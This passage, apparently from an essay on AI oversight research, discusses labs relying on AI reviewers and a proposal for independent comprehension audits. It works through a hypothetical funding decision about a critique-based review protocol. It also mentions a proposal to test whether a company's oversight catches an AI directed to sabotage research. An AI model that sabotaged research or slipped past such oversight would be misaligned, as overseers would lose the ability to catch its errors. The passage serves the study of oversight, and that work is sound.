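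Less formal AI review is already common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read another's output. The researcher thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. At Anthropic, the creator of Claude Code described a development process that relies on automatic reviews, with people stepping in only for exceptions. Laboratories are therefore adopting AI reviewers faster than researchers are publishing tests of how well people can use them to supervise AI.

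Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose a remedy that doesn't depend on any protocol. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Their paper also discusses a proposal by Chan and colleagues to check whether a company's normal oversight catches an AI that has been directed to sabotage research. This would test oversight under real working conditions, which almost none of the experiments with human judges have done.

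### One funding decision

Suppose a protocol based on critiques raises model judges' accuracy from 70% to 85%. Researchers then randomly assign 200 people to use either the protocol or plain review, and find no effect. The protocol costs $50 per answer, compared with $5 for plain review.

The result with people is weaker evidence than it looks. If each person gave one verdict, the study had about a one-in-four chance of missing a 15-point gain and almost a nine-in-ten chance of missing a five-point gain. But even a real gain might not justify the protocol's cost. For $5,000, a company could give 1,000 answers a plain review or use the protocol on 100. If 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and plain review catches 30% of those, it finds 15 mistakes. A random 100 of the answers would contain about five mistakes, so even a perfect protocol would find fewer than plain review. The protocol could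 be worth its price only if an inexpensive method first picked out the answers most likely to be wrong, or if a single missed mistake would do extreme damage.

None of the people and organisations described here has ruled on this case, but their reasons suggest what each would do.

- **Cotra** would probably pay researchers to find out why people didn't benefit, revise the protocol and try again with people. Learning to help less capable overseers is the point of the practice she wanted.
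- **The MIRI commenters** would probably put the money into understanding models' internals. Yudkowsky expected 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning to work poorly, so he wanted funders to describe the problem and leave the choice of method open.
- **Redwood** would have more reason to follow up the success with model judges, since it expects AI systems to take over the work. It would want to know whether those judges are also reliable on open-ended research with no answer key.
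- **UK AISI** would have reason to investigate the difference between people and models. In the safety case, a model simulates human judges during training. If it responds to critiques in a way that people don't, it may be a poor simulation. It may also simply be a better judge, but the developers would then need separate evidence of that.
- **A laboratory** might test the protocol as a training signal, because model judges are the ones it would use. The cost per verdict would matter less if the training prevented mistakes that people would otherwise have to find.
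- **Bodkin and his co-authors** would probably fund audits. They think the volume of AI output is already overwhelming reviewers, and a protocol that costs ten times as much would make that worse.

A small follow-up would help with most of these choices. Researchers could have ten people and several models judge 40 of the critiques and ask each judge to say what they checked. The models should also judge the same answers without critiques but with the same amount of computation. If they do as well without critiques, the critiques weren't responsible for the gain, and funders can drop the protocol. If the critiques do help the models, but people reject correct ones because they can't understand them, the next grant should go to clearer critiques or better training for the judges. If people understand the critiques and still reach the same verdicts as in plain review, another study with 2,000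 people would be a poor use of the money.
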